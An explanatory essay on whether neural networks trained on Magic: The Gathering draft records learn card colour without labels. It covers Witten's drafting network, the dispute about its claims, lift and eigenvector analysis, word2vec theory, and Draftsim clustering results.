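# Whether neural networks trained on game data learn concepts such as colour without labels

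## What was claimed about the card-drafting network, and what was disputed?

Neural networks are computer programs with many adjustable numbers, which an automatic procedure sets by fitting the program's output to examples. Programmers often train them on records of games, which tend to list what the players did without the facts that explain it. A record of a card game may identify each card by a serial number and leave out its colour, cost and text. Colour still affects which cards occur together, but the network receives it neither as input nor as a label (an answer attached to the training examples). Whether a network can still learn such a hidden property is partly a technical question and partly a philosophical one, since people describe the outcome with words like "concept", "represent" and "understand".

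In *Teaching an AI to Draft Magic* (2019), Zachary Witten described training a small neural network to imitate how people choose cards in the game Magic: The Gathering. He wrote that the network understood the concept of colour. Critics answered that it contained no representation of colour at all. The disagreement depends on some details of the game and the network.

### Drafting and colour

In Magic, two players usually compete, each with their own deck. They spend mana to cast most cards, and get it mainly from cards called lands. Mana comes in five colours, and each of the five basic lands produces one: white from Plains, blue from Islands, black from Swamps, red from Mountains and green from Forests. A card's mana cost is printed on it as a row of symbols. A card with a blue symbol in its cost is blue, and a player without blue mana cannot normally cast it. Some cards have symbols of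 several colours and need all of them. A few have no coloured symbols, and these colourless cards fit into any deck.

A draft is a form of the game in which players build their decks on the spot. *Booster Draft*, by the publisher Wizards of the Coast, specifies two to eight players and decks of at least 40 cards. *Predicting Human Card Selection in Magic* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2021) describes the usual table of eight. Everyone opens a pack of 15 cards, takes one and passes the other 14 to a neighbour. Each player then takes one card from the 14 that arrive, one from the next 13, and so on until the packs are empty. Two more rounds follow, so every player makes 45 picks. A player's pool is the set of cards they have taken so far.

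About half the cards in a player's pool are never played. According to Star City Games' *How To Play Magic*, a drafted deck normally has about 23 cards from the pool and 17 lands. Players don't have to draft basic lands, which are provided. The 23 cards are usually of two colours, though a deck may have one, three or occasionally more.

Drafters stop at two colours because a deck with more colours is less likely to draw the lands it needs. A player starts with seven cards from a deck of 40. If *k* of the lands yield blue mana, the chance that the opening hand contains at least one of them is 1 − C(40 − *k*, 7)/C(40, 7), where C(*n*, 7) is the number of ways to choose seven cards from *n*. If all 17 lands yield blue, the chance is about 99%. In a two-colour deck with eight lands for blue, it is about 82%. In a five-colour deck with three lands for blue, it is about 45%, and the player will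 often hold cards they cannot cast. A one-colour deck would be more reliable than a two-colour one, but a drafter must find some 23 worthwhile cards in packs shared with seven other people, and one colour seldom provides enough.

Colour therefore influences which cards players pick. Someone who holds four good blue cards has a reason to take a fifth over a slightly better red one. Bertram and colleagues found signs of this in 107,949 drafts from Draftsim, a website where people practise drafting against simulated opponents. Players took the most popular card, which was colourless, in 98% of the cases in which they could. They took the second most popular, a white card, in only 77%, and Bertram and colleagues suggest that many who passed it up had probably settled on other colours already. The evidence is noisy because the data also include picks by players who change colour halfway, gamble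 on a strong card they may never use, or take a card to keep it from a neighbour.

### The network

Witten's data consisted of 2,130 drafts sent to him by the owner of a drafting site called Magic Flooey. All were drafts of Guilds of Ravnica, a set (a release of cards that people draft together) with about 250 different cards. Each draft has 45 picks, so the data contained nearly 96,000 decisions.

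He turned each decision into three lists of *N* numbers, where *N* is the number of different cards, here 250. The first list represents the pack, with a 1 at the position of every card on offer and a 0 everywhere else. The second represents the pool and gives the number of copies of each card the player has already taken. The input consists of these two lists, 2*N* or 500 numbers in total. The target is the third list, with a single 1 at the position of the card the human took.

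A one-hot code, a list with a single 1 among zeros, identifies an item and carries no other information about it. With four cards in the game, the codes would be (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0), (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,0,1), and any two of them are equally far apart, whether the cards are both blue or one is blue and the other red. The pack and pool lists are sums of such codes, so they carry no other information about the cards either. Numbering the cards in order of colour would not have changed this, because a network of this type has no information about which positions are neighbours. Witten acknowledged this, writing that to his model each card was "just a random integer between 1 and 250".

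Between input and output Witten put two dense layers of 512 units each. A unit takes all the numbers from the stage below, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple curved or bent function. A layer is a row of such units working side by side, and it is dense if every unit receives every number from below. In symbols, with *x* for the input and *f* for the bent function:

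h₁ = f(W₁x + b₁)

h₂ = f(W₂h₁ + b₂)

p = softmax(W₃h₂ + b₃)

A network of these dimensions has about 647,000 adjustable numbers, which are the tables of weights W and the constants b. The softmax step turns the 250 final scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, giving each card a probability of being the human's choice. Witten also added dropout, which switches off a random share of the units during training so that the network does not depend on a few of them.

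Training starts from random weights. The procedure feeds in each decision from the record, compares the 250 probabilities with the card the human took, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that card more probable. It goes through the record many times. No step uses colour labels, but if people with blue cards in their pool tend to take more blue cards, any shift that raises the scores of blue cards after blue pools will improve the fit, and training will tend to keep it.

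The network stores what it learns about each card in specific weights. Multiplying W₁ by a one-hot code picks out one column of W₁, a list of 512 numbers, and that column is everything the card contributes to the first layer. A list of numbers that represents an item in a trained network is called an embedding. Witten's design gives each card two columns in W₁, one for when the card is in the pack and one for when it is in the pool. Each card also has a row in W₃, which determines how the network scores it as a possible pick. All three lists are random at the start of training. Afterwards, two blue cards could have similar lists even though their codes had nothing in common.

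The trained network agreed with the human pick 59% of the time, which Witten rounds to 60% at the top of the article. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. The last card in a pack is always picked, and a random choice between the last two matches the human pick half the time. In *AI solutions for drafting in Magic*, Ward, Brooks, Troha and colleagues (2020) measured 22.15% agreement for random picking on drafts of the same format, almost exactly the average of 1/15, 1/14 and so on up to 1.

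Witten also tried a linear classifier, which connects the 500 inputs directly to the 250 scores, and it reached 50%. This simpler model has a separate weight for each pairing of a card in the pool with a card to be scored. It can therefore learn, for example, that holding card 17 should raise the score of card 40, and such pairwise weights might be enough to produce picks of matching colour. So the nine points gained by adding layers do not measure how much the network learned about colour.

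The percentage also measures agreement with particular people, so it is weak evidence of good drafting. Witten got similar accuracy from other models trained on Draftsim's records, but he thought their picks were worse. He blamed the Draftsim users, who had no stakes and picked worse themselves. His network also had less information than a human drafter. With eight players and 15-card packs, a pack returns after eight picks with seven cards left, and an attentive player can work out which colours the neighbours are taking. Witten left this history out because including it would have added 45 lists and made the input about 24 times as long, which he judged too much for the data he had.

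### The claim and the evidence for it

"The model definitely understands the concept of color," Witten wrote. He argued that a deck usually has only two or three colours, so a player who has taken a blue card should favour blue afterwards. Nobody had given the model this rule or labelled the blue cards. He said it had learned both from which cards people often drafted together.

His evidence came from reading through some of the drafts in his test set, which he had kept out of training. He compared the model's choice with the human's at every pick, in a notebook he published with the article. He described himself as a decent player and saw nothing obviously wrong with the model's picks, and he tended to prefer them where they differed from the human's. He said he was biased and invited readers to look for themselves.

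This is reasonable evidence, from someone able to recognise it, that the model's picks often matched the colours of the pool. It is weaker than it may look because Witten gave no count of matching picks and no figure to compare it with. If the cards in a pack were spread evenly over five colours, a picker that ignored colour would still match one of the drafter's two colours about two times in five. The pools were also chosen by humans. At each stage the model received a person's earlier picks, already mostly in matching colours, and had to add one card, which is easier than drafting 45 cards alone and ending with a two-colour deck. Witten did not examine the embeddings or the layers, so the picks are only indirect evidence of what the network represented internally.

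### The dispute

In the online discussion that followed, one critic called the claim a serious misreading of the evidence. The critic argued that the network received only each card's index in the set, so it had no representation of any characteristic of a card, including colour. On this view, it picked cards of particular colours because it had learned to reproduce the recorded decks, which had particular colours.

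The lack of colour information in the input does not show that the network could not represent colour after training. Its weights were also shaped by 96,000 human decisions, which depended on colour. Several people made this point in reply. One compared the network with word2vec, a program that also starts with arbitrary numbers for words and learns the rest from the words that appear near them. The critic answered that such programs model only which words occur together, and that people who already know the meanings read them into the result.

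The critic also thought that Witten had tested the network on its ability to reproduce decks from its own training data, in which case matching colours might show only that it had memorised them. A defender pointed out that predicting the usual choice in a given situation is a different task from reciting a particular deck. The evidence favours the defender. Bertram and colleagues calculate that a single player in a draft could make more than 2 × 10³⁶ different sequences of picks, so beyond the first few picks hardly any pool in a new draft will have an exact copy among 2,130 old ones. Witten's article does not state which drafts he used to compute the 59%, but the ones he read through came from the test set, and memorising old decks would have helped little with those.

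A better objection was that a card is blue because of the blue mana symbol in its cost, not because of the blue cards around it. A network that had learned only which cards go together, the critic argued, would have learned a consequence of colour and not colour itself. One reply was that the two are causally connected, because blue cards turn up together when people pick them for their shared symbol. That is true, and it explains how information about the symbol could reach the network. It does not settle the objection, since a pattern is different from its cause. Someone who knew only which cards are picked together could sort them correctly into five groups without knowing that one of the groups needs Islands.

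The critic concluded that the network could do nothing with a card that was not in its training data, whereas a human can read the new card's cost and play it. There was no real disagreement about this. Witten himself had proposed adding card descriptions from a public database, MTGJSON, so that a model could draft a new set before any data existed on how people drafted it.

The critic also asked where in the model's structure colour is represented, if the model represents it. In an image-recognition network, researchers can point to the layers and display the features that each has learned. Without comparable evidence, there is only the model's behaviour, which may resemble a human's but have a different cause. Many tasks that people once thought would need reasoning have turned out to be doable by plain classification.

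Some defenders of the claim pointed to the hidden layers, where they expected cards of similar colour to lie close together. That was a sensible guess, and the columns of W₁ make it quite precise, but nobody in the discussion reported having looked. Another defender was more careful and conceded that there was no proof that this network had learned a meaningful embedding. He suggested adding some new cards to the data and resuming training. If the old network learned them faster than a fresh one did, then it had already organised its cards in some useful way.

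Another defender instead rejected the demand, arguing that a model that picks synonyms as well as a person does understands synonyms, at least within that task, whether or not anyone can see how. The defender added that nobody can point to where the understanding of language sits in a human head either. The critic replied that success at a task can be explained without understanding, even if humans use understanding to do the same task. Even if the defender is right in general, the argument depends on how well the network performs, and Witten had measured only its agreement with human picks over all 45 stages of a draft. Some of that agreement comes from strong cards, which people take early whatever their taste, and he had not separated their effect from that of colour.

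### Four questions in place of one

Much of the dispute arose because people used "understands" to mean several different things. Each meaning requires different evidence, and a network could satisfy one without satisfying another.

One can test whether the network picks cards that match the colour of its pool by looking only at its output. One could show it the same pack twice, once with a pool of blue cards and once with a pool of red ones, and check whether the top-scoring card changes to match. Counting how often this happens over many packs would replace Witten's impression with a measurement.

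A network that picks cards matching the colours it already has might have learned only thousands of separate associations between pairs of cards. Colour counts as encoded only if it can be read from the network's internal numbers, and an experiment can test this to answer the critic's question, "where is it?" The usual method is to fit a probe, a small separate model that predicts a card's colour from those numbers. The probe must work on held-out cards, which the network met in training but which were not used to fit the probe. Otherwise the probe may simply have memorised each card's colour.

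A layer can contain information about colour that doesn't affect the network's output. A deliberate change to the layer's numbers, called an intervention, can test whether the network uses that information. Suppose a probe reads "blue" from the numbers for a certain card in the pool. The intervention changes those numbers so that the probe would read "red" and leaves everything else alone. The network uses the colour information only if this change makes it favour red cards.

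The network may encode something other than colour. In a set where people almost always draft blue together with black, for example, it might encode "goes into the blue-black deck". A probe for blue would still find a signal, because most cards with that property are blue or black, and an intervention might even shift the picks in the expected direction. But the network would be unable to tell a blue card from a black one, which any player can do by looking at the cost. The critic's remark about the mana symbol applies here, and even a very high count of matching picks would not answer it.

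## How can colour be recovered from a record of which cards are taken together?

Even if a drafting record identifies cards only by number, it shows how often two cards ended up in the same pool. When players build two-colour decks, cards that share a colour tend to end up together more often. With enough drafts, one can infer the colours from these counts. A network trained on the same record can arrive at a similar result.

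### Lift

Raw counts are a poor guide, because two popular cards will often share a pool even if nobody wants them together. The usual correction is to divide by what chance would produce. Let P(i) be the probability that a random card from a random pool is card i, and P(i,j) the probability that two random cards from the same pool are i and j. If the two were independent, P(i,j) would equal P(i)P(j). The lift of the pair is the ratio between the two:

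lift(i,j) = P(i,j) / (P(i) P(j))

A lift of 1 means the cards occur together as often as chance predicts, a lift of 2 means twice as often, and a lift of 0 means never. *AI solutions for drafting in Magic* uses this ratio to measure what players call synergy.

The logarithm of lift is called pointwise mutual information. It is 0 for independent cards, positive for cards that players take together more often than chance would predict, and negative for cards they take together less often. The logarithm is convenient because a network like Witten's ends with a softmax step, in which adding a number to a card's score multiplies its odds against the other cards. The natural logarithm of 2.5 is 0.92, so adding 0.92 to a card's score makes the card 2.5 times as likely relative to the rest.

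Witten's training data contain the necessary pairs directly, because each decision pairs the chosen card with every card already in the pool. A draft of 45 picks gives 0 + 1 + 2 + ... + 44 = 990 pairs, the number in a finished pool of 45, so one pass through the record covers every pair in every pool once. The network also receives the pack, so it can allow for cards that people took because there was nothing better.

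The counts for single pairs are often too small to be useful. Witten's 2,130 drafts contain about 2.1 million pairs, and 250 cards can form 31,125 different pairs, so an average pair occurs about 68 times. Pairs of rare cards occur far less often. In the set that *AI solutions for drafting in Magic* analyses, one pack in eight has a card of the highest rarity, and there are 16 such cards. If people picked at random, each of these cards would appear in about 50 of the 2,130 pools, and any two of them would share a pool about once. One more shared pool would double the estimated lift of that pair. But the 50 pools with a given card also contain about 2,200 other cards, which is plenty to find out which colours it goes with. Comparing cards by all their companions is therefore much safer than relying on any one pair.

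### Five colours in a ring

Guilds of Ravnica, the set in Witten's data, promotes five of the ten possible colour pairs: white-red, red-blue, blue-black, black-green and green-white. These pairs form a ring in which every colour has two neighbours. As an invented example, suppose that each player chooses one of these pairs at random and takes only cards of its two colours, in equal numbers. Suppose also that every colour has the same number of cards and that all cards are equally popular.

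For two random cards from one pool to be both blue, the player must have chosen red-blue or blue-black, which has a probability of 2/5. Each of the two cards is then blue with probability 1/2, so the total is 2/5 × 1/4 = 1/10. Independent cards would both be blue with probability 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25. The lift is 1/10 divided by 1/25, or 2.5. For a blue card followed by a black one, only the blue-black players count, so the probability is 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20 and the lift is 1.25. Blue and white never occur together, so their lift is 0. The full table is:

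| | White | Red | Blue | Black | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Red | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Green | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

Someone who has only the record would instead start with a table that has one row and one column for each of the 250 cards, in arbitrary order. But in this example, any two blue cards have identical rows, because they go equally well with every other card. Sorting the cards by their rows would produce five groups of 50, which are the colours.

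Rows in real data are never identical, so one needs a method that tolerates noise, and the standard one uses eigenvectors. One assigns each colour a number, then replaces each number with a weighted sum of all five, taking the weights from that colour's row in the table. This changes the pattern of most lists of numbers. An eigenvector is a list that keeps its pattern, because every number in it is multiplied by the same factor, called its eigenvalue. One can rebuild the table by adding up its eigenvectors' patterns, each in proportion to its eigenvalue. Patterns with large eigenvalues therefore account for most of the table, and those with small ones are often noise.

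The simplest eigenvector is the list 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. Every row of the table adds up to 5, so each 1 becomes a 5 and the eigenvalue is 5. This list gives every colour the same number, so it does not help to tell them apart. A more useful eigenvector is 1 for white, 0.31 for red, −0.81 for blue, −0.81 for black and 0.31 for green. White's new number is 2.5 × 1 + 1.25 × 0.31 + 1.25 × 0.31, or about 3.27. Blue's is 1.25 × 0.31 − 2.5 × 0.81 − 1.25 × 0.81, or about −2.65, which is also 3.27 times its old number. The list 0, 0.95, 0.59, −0.59, −0.95, in the same colour order, has the same eigenvalue.

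Using these two lists as horizontal and vertical coordinates places the five colours at the corners of a regular pentagon, in the order of the ring. The remaining two eigenvectors, which have an eigenvalue of only 0.48, also form a pentagon, but its adjacent colours are the ones nobody drafts together. All five eigenvalues are given by 2.5 + 2.5 cos(2πk/5), with k running from 0 to 4.

The same calculation works on the table of 250 cards and doesn't require knowing their colours. With 50 cards in each colour, the five original eigenvalues become 50 times as large, and the other 245 are 0. The eigenvectors give the same number to all cards of one colour, so a plot of the 250 cards on the pentagon's two coordinates would show five points, with 50 cards on each. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) derives a similar result for words that have several hidden yes-or-no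 attributes. The leading eigenvector of the lift table is again nearly constant, and later ones correspond to the attributes.

Real drafters also take cards outside their two colours. Suppose that a share *e* of everybody's cards comes at random from all five colours. Each lift then moves towards 1, according to the formula

new lift = 1 + (1 − e)² × (old lift − 1)

If 30% of the cards are random, the lifts of 2.5, 1.25 and 0 become 1.74, 1.12 and 0.51. The eigenvectors do not change, so the colours keep the same positions. The eigenvalue of the pentagon falls from 3.27 to 1.60, so the pattern is fainter and takes more data to detect.

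### The same colours without the ring

If all ten colour pairs are equally popular, two blue cards still have a lift of 2.5, because 4 of the 10 pairs include blue and 4/10 × 1/4 is again 1/10. Any two different colours appear together in only one of the 10 pairs, so their joint probability is 1/10 × 1/4 = 1/40 and their lift is 0.625. The table has 2.5 on its diagonal and 0.625 everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are 5 for the constant list and 1.875 for each of the other four eigenvectors.

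The colours no longer form a ring, because each is now equally far from the other four. This arrangement needs four dimensions, and since the four eigenvalues are equal, no two directions are more important than the others. A two-dimensional plot would arrange the colours according to small random variations in the data and might look quite different for a second batch of drafts.

The cards, mana symbols and rules are the same in both examples, and only the players' habits differ, so the geometry in such data reflects drafting habits. For example, the back of every Magic card shows five coloured dots in a circle, in the order white, blue, black, red, green. A network trained on Guilds of Ravnica might produce a ring, but there is no reason to expect that order, because the set promotes different colour pairings.

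In both examples the five colours remain distinct because no two have the same row, but this is not guaranteed. If everyone drafted either white-red or blue-black, a blue card would have a lift of 2 with every blue and every black card. Blue and black would then have identical rows, and no method could separate them by lift alone. This is the extreme form of the blue-black problem that any claim about colour has to deal with. The two colours can be separated only if some people in the record combined one of them with a third colour.

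### From a table to a trained network

Training does not compute eigenvectors, and the simplest explanation for its connection with the lift table is that the model has limited storage. Suppose a model gives each card a list of ten numbers and predicts how well two cards go together by taking the inner product of their lists (multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results). It has 2,500 adjustable numbers for the 31,125 pairs of different cards, so it cannot store every pair separately. It can predict well only if cards with similar companions have similar lists. In the ring example, two numbers per card can capture much of the pattern. If each card's two numbers are the coordinates of its colour on the pentagon, the inner product is 1 for two cards of the same colour, 0.31 for neighbouring colours and −0.81 for the rest.

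Word2vec, the program that came up in the dispute about Witten's network, works in much this way. It reads through text and collects real pairs, which are words that occur near each other. It also makes up false pairs from words that it draws independently. Each word has a list of numbers, and training adjusts the lists so that the inner product is high for real pairs and low for false ones. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what this procedure aims at. Suppose there are *k* false pairs for each real one. A given pair (i,j) then comes up as a real pair in proportion to P(i,j) and as a false pair in proportion to *k* P(i)P(j). The correct odds that it is real are therefore lift(i,j)/*k*. Since word2vec treats the inner product as the logarithm of these odds, the best possible value is

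log lift(i,j) − log k

So the inner products move towards each pair's pointwise mutual information minus a constant. Levy and Goldberg call this an implicit factorisation because it amounts to writing one very large table as the product of two much narrower ones.

That result assumes lists long enough to reproduce the whole table, which in practice they never are. With shorter lists the model can only approximate the table, and for about a decade it was unclear which approximation it finds. Minimising the squared error fails because the logarithm of a lift near 0 is a huge negative number, so the fit uses most of its capacity on pairs that hardly ever occur. In the ring example, half of the pairs of different colours have a lift of 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity.

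Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, compared word2vec with a least-squares fit to the pointwise mutual information. Both gave each word in a 10,000-word vocabulary a list of 200 numbers, based on 2 billion words of Wikipedia. Word2vec's lists solved 68.0% of a standard collection of analogies, such as man is to woman as king is to queen, while the least-squares lists solved 8.4%.

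They then replaced word2vec's training objective with a close approximation that they could solve exactly. In the simplest setting, its target for each pair is

2 × (lift − 1) / (lift + 1)

This is close to the logarithm when lift is near 1, but it never falls below −2. Karkada and colleagues proved that training on the simplified objective finds the eigenvectors of this target table with the largest eigenvalues, as many as the length of the lists allows. The resulting lists solved 65.1% of the analogies, almost as many as word2vec's. The three leading directions had clear topics (biography, government and geography), while directions around the hundredth had no obvious meaning. The proof assumes a particular weighting of the pairs and one list per word, whereas word2vec has two, so the close match in the experiments is an important part of the evidence.

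For the ring of colours, this target changes the lifts of 2.5, 1.25 and 0 to 0.86, 0.22 and −2. The eigenvalue of the pentagon is now 4.23, and the other eigenvalues are all negative (−0.74 twice, and −2.70 for the constant list). A model with one list per card cannot use negative eigenvalues, because the inner product of a list with itself is never negative. It would therefore learn only the pentagon, even if its lists had room for more. If all ten pairs were equally popular, it would have four directions to learn, each with an eigenvalue of 1.32.

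*MTG-GloVe-Commander* also shows directly that colour can be recovered from Magic decks. A developer called nishtahir used GloVe, a method similar to word2vec, on five million pairs of cards that occur together in decks for Commander, another form of the game. The model had no access to the text of the cards, and it gave each of the 25,537 cards a list of 128 numbers. Wrath of God is a white card that destroys all creatures. If one takes its list, subtracts the list for Plains (the land for white mana) and adds the list for Swamp (the land for black mana), the nearest card is Damnation, a black card with the same effect.

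The developer chose these examples and reports no success rate, only "moderately high accuracy". The next four cards after Damnation are well-known black cards and lands with different functions, so the calculation may mostly find popular cards for black decks. Another example starts from Swords to Plowshares, a white card that removes one creature, and replaces Plains with Mountain. The nearest card is Blasphemous Act, which is red as intended but matches the function only roughly, because it damages every creature at once. Commander is also an easier case than drafting, because its rules forbid cards outside the colours of a deck's leading card, while a drafter's pool contains many cards picked for plans that were later abandoned.

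### Which distinctions a network learns first

Neural networks learned unlabelled properties before word2vec. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton trained a small network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each. The input was a one-hot code for a person and another for a relationship such as "father", and the network had to produce the right relative. The person's code first passed through just six units. After training, some of these units responded to nationality, some to the branch of the family, and some to generation, although Hinton had supplied none of these properties. A father is always one generation above his child, so a unit for generation helped with dozens of separate facts across both trees. The network could also answer most of the few questions that Hinton had left out of training.

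Hinton's network was too complicated for an exact account of how it learned. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives an exact account for simpler networks, which have no nonlinear functions between layers. The network has one hidden layer. Its input identifies an item, such as a canary, and its output lists the item's properties, such as whether it can fly. The paper's smallest example has four items (canary, salmon, oak and rose). The strongest pattern in the data is the same for all four, so it doesn't separate them, like the constant list for the colours. The next strongest separates animals from plants, and weaker patterns separate bird from fish and tree from flower.

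Starting from small random weights, the network learns each pattern separately, and the strong ones come first. A pattern of strength *s* takes a time of roughly

(τ/s) × ln(s/ε)

where τ depends on the learning rate and ε is the small value at which the pattern starts. Apart from the logarithm, a pattern with twice the strength takes half the time. For a while there is almost no progress on a pattern, and then it appears rather suddenly. In between, the network can make systematic mistakes. After it has separated animals from plants but before it has separated birds from fish, for instance, its prediction that a salmon can fly goes up for a time, because canaries can. A network without a hidden layer learns all patterns at about the same time and never goes through such a phase.

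This theory would apply to a network that receives one card and has to predict a random companion from the same pool. When all cards are equally common, the table that drives its learning is the lift table multiplied by a constant. In the ring example, the network would learn the pentagon about seven times as fast as the two weaker directions, since 3.27 is about seven times 0.48. When all ten colour pairs are equally popular, it would learn its four directions together. Witten's network is nonlinear and also receives the pack, so these figures are only a rough guide to it.

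Saxe and colleagues also calculated how large and how clear a category must be for such a network to learn it at all. Their condition is that the following quantity exceeds 1:

(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × K₁K₂ / √(N₁N₂)

The category consists of K₁ out of N₁ items and K₂ out of N₂ properties. A property of the category occurs with probability *p* in its members, and the background rate is *q*. The first factor measures how much the category stands out from the noise, and the second measures its size. In Magic, colour has a great advantage over smaller categories because of its size. Suppose 250 cards serve as both the items and the properties. For a colour with 50 cards, the second factor is 50 × 50/250 = 10, so the first need only exceed 0.1. For a theme with eight cards, such as decks built around one kind of creature, the second factor is about 0.26, so the first must exceed 3.9.

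Smaller themes usually sit inside a colour or a colour pair, so the network should learn the colours first and subdivide them later. Text has a similar structure. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) measured co-occurrence between words in a taxonomy and found that it is positive for closely related words and falls quickly towards zero as the distance between them grows. The paper traces the hierarchical arrangement of concepts in embeddings to the leading eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table.

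Most of these exact results depend on a simplified training objective. Witten used the softmax objective, which is also used to train language models to predict the next word. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the analysis to that objective and likewise describes concepts as leading directions in the statistics of the training data. Exact formulas for how learning proceeds over time are still limited to the simplified objective.

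### Cards that never share a pool

Research on the names of months shows why the critics of Witten's claim had too narrow a view of co-occurrence. They took it to mean which cards appear next to which. If a network could learn only this, it would have no basis for treating two blue cards alike unless it had seen them together.

In language models, the embeddings of the twelve months form a circle in calendar order. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain that this happens because how often two months occur together in text depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. In a lift table with this property, as in the table for the five colours in a ring, each row is a shifted copy of the one above. The eigenvectors of all such tables are waves that run around the ring and come in pairs,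 a sine and a cosine. The slowest pair usually has the largest eigenvalue and puts the items on a circle, where the five colours form the pentagon.

They then removed every co-occurrence of two months from the English Wikipedia statistics for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, and computed an embedding of 1,000 numbers for each word. The months still formed a circle in the right order. They left May out of the plot because it is also an ordinary verb. The information about order came from other words, such as "ski", which occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach", which occurs more often near "August". A handful of such seasonal words was enough to restore the order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

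The mathematics is the same as for drafts, with the time of year in place of the player's colour pair. Each word is more common in texts about certain times of year, just as each card is more common in the pools of certain players. If *z* stands for the season or the colour pair, and words or cards are otherwise independent, then

lift(i,j) = sum over z of P(z) × [P(i|z)/P(i)] × [P(j|z)/P(j)]

where P(i|z) is the probability of item i given z. The hidden property affects every pair of items at once. The more items it affects, the larger its eigenvalues become, whereas deleting the months' mutual pairs changes only 144 entries of an enormous table. Karkada and colleagues prove that the effect of such a deletion on the leading eigenvectors disappears as the number of seasonal words grows.

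For Magic, this means that two blue cards can receive similar embeddings even if nobody drafted them together, as long as they were drafted with similar cards. One could test this by deleting every pool that contains both cards from a drafting network's training data, retraining the network, and checking whether their embeddings are still close. A network that had only stored which pairs occurred would fail this test.

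### Networks with room to spare

The argument from storage assumes that the model has limited room because each card has only a few numbers, but Witten's network gives each of about 250 cards a list of 512 numbers in the first layer. That is enough room to give every card a list unrelated to all the others and let the later layers record the pairs individually, so the network doesn't have to place the blue cards together.

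In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues found that such structure can appear anyway. They created artificial networks of points joined by links, such as a centre with many separate paths leading from it, and trained models to recall which points are directly linked. The models received no information about longer connections, and the first and last points of a path, several steps apart, never occurred together. Yet the embeddings of these two points ended up more similar than those of points on different paths. This happened in transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) and, for small examples, also in a simple three-layer network.

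Noroozizadeh and colleagues distinguish two ways to memorise the links. In an associative memory, each point has an arbitrary list of numbers, its embedding, and a separate table of weights stores which points are linked. In a geometric memory, the embeddings themselves are arranged so that linked points are close. The small models that formed a geometric memory also had room for an associative one, since they still learned all the links when their embeddings were frozen at random starting values. Lack of room therefore does not explain why the geometric kind forms. The associative kind is also easier to reach, taking two training steps in one small example, compared with about 100 for the geometric kind. The geometry did not depend on dropout or a penalty for large weights, since it also appeared in wide models without either.

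It is still not known why training builds the geometry. In a two-layer model, training gradually removed the weaker eigenvectors by itself, even when each point was represented by more numbers than there were points. This has only partly been proved. In transformers the geometry is less tidy, perhaps because the two kinds of memory are mixed.

Draft data should favour shared structure more than these artificial links do, because a card that goes well with ten blue cards will very probably go well with an eleventh, whereas no artificial link can be guessed from the others. Witten's data set is also small, so many pairs are too rare to learn one by one. His network therefore probably arranged its cards at least partly by colour. But the models with frozen embeddings recalled every link without any such arrangement, so a drafting network's success at predicting picks cannot show whether it has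 arranged its cards by colour or stored the pairs individually.

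## What do networks trained on Magic drafts show?

Witten did not look inside his network. Other researchers have trained similar networks on far more drafts, and one group published a picture of how its network arranged the cards. Judging such a picture requires knowing how much of the pattern is already in the drafts.

### The drafts without a network

*AI solutions for drafting in Magic* reports the lift of every pair of cards in Core Set 2019, a set with 265 different cards, from the 107,949 Draftsim drafts that Bertram and colleagues also used. To draw the result as a map, it converts each lift to a distance:

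distance(i,j) = 1 − lift(i,j) / (largest lift in the table)

The pair with the highest lift gets a distance of 0, and a pair that never shares a pool gets 1. Multidimensional scaling, a standard method, then arranges 265 points on a flat page to match these distances as closely as possible. Neither step uses the cards' colours, which are added only once the points are in place.

In Core Set 2019, the points formed clusters that mostly followed colour. Ixalan's designers built that set around tribes of creatures that work well together, so its clusters followed the tribes instead.

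Dan Troha, who runs Draftsim and co-wrote the paper, had described such plots in more detail in a 2018 article for the site. His Ixalan plot includes the follow-up set Rivals of Ixalan and uses about 10,000 drafts. Vampires, which are white and black, form a tight group on one side, and Merfolk, which are green and blue, form another on the opposite side. Pirates and Dinosaurs have three colours each and are more spread out. Neither Vampires nor Merfolk are red, and the red cards have a region to themselves.

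Colour still mattered in Ixalan because players needed the right mana, but it was no longer the best short description of which cards went together. A network trained on these drafts would probably learn the tribes at least as readily as the colours, and someone reading its picks might conclude that it understood Vampires. Colour may still be present in the Ixalan data, in directions too weak to appear on a two-dimensional plot.

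Even for Core Set 2019, the two-dimensional plot misleadingly shows white and black cards as a single cluster. Troha found that they separate in three dimensions. Players combined these two colours more often than any others, so their clusters were the closest to each other, and the method merged them because two dimensions didn't leave enough room to keep them apart.

### Cards that players draft against their colour

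Troha also looked for individual cards whose points lay far from the others of their colour. Sarkhan's Unsealing costs only red mana, but it rewards a player for having large creatures, which are common in green. Players treated it as a red-green card, and its point lies well away from the main red cluster. Aethershield Artificer, a white card that strengthens artifact creatures and suits a blue-white artifact deck, also lies apart from the other white cards.

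Scapeshift is green, but it lies closer to the artifacts, which are mostly colourless, than to the other green cards. Troha calls it completely unplayable in a draft. Some Draftsim users took it anyway, whatever colours they were playing, because they like to collect rare cards.

Unpopular cards cause a further distortion. In a comment below the article, Arseny Khakhalin, who did much of the analysis, explained that Naturalize, a green card, and Smelt, a red one, often share a pool "just because nobody wants them". Both tend to be left over at the end of a pack, when the last player has no choice but to take them. Two very strong cards of different colours rarely share a pool, because a player who has one is reluctant to switch colours when the other appears.

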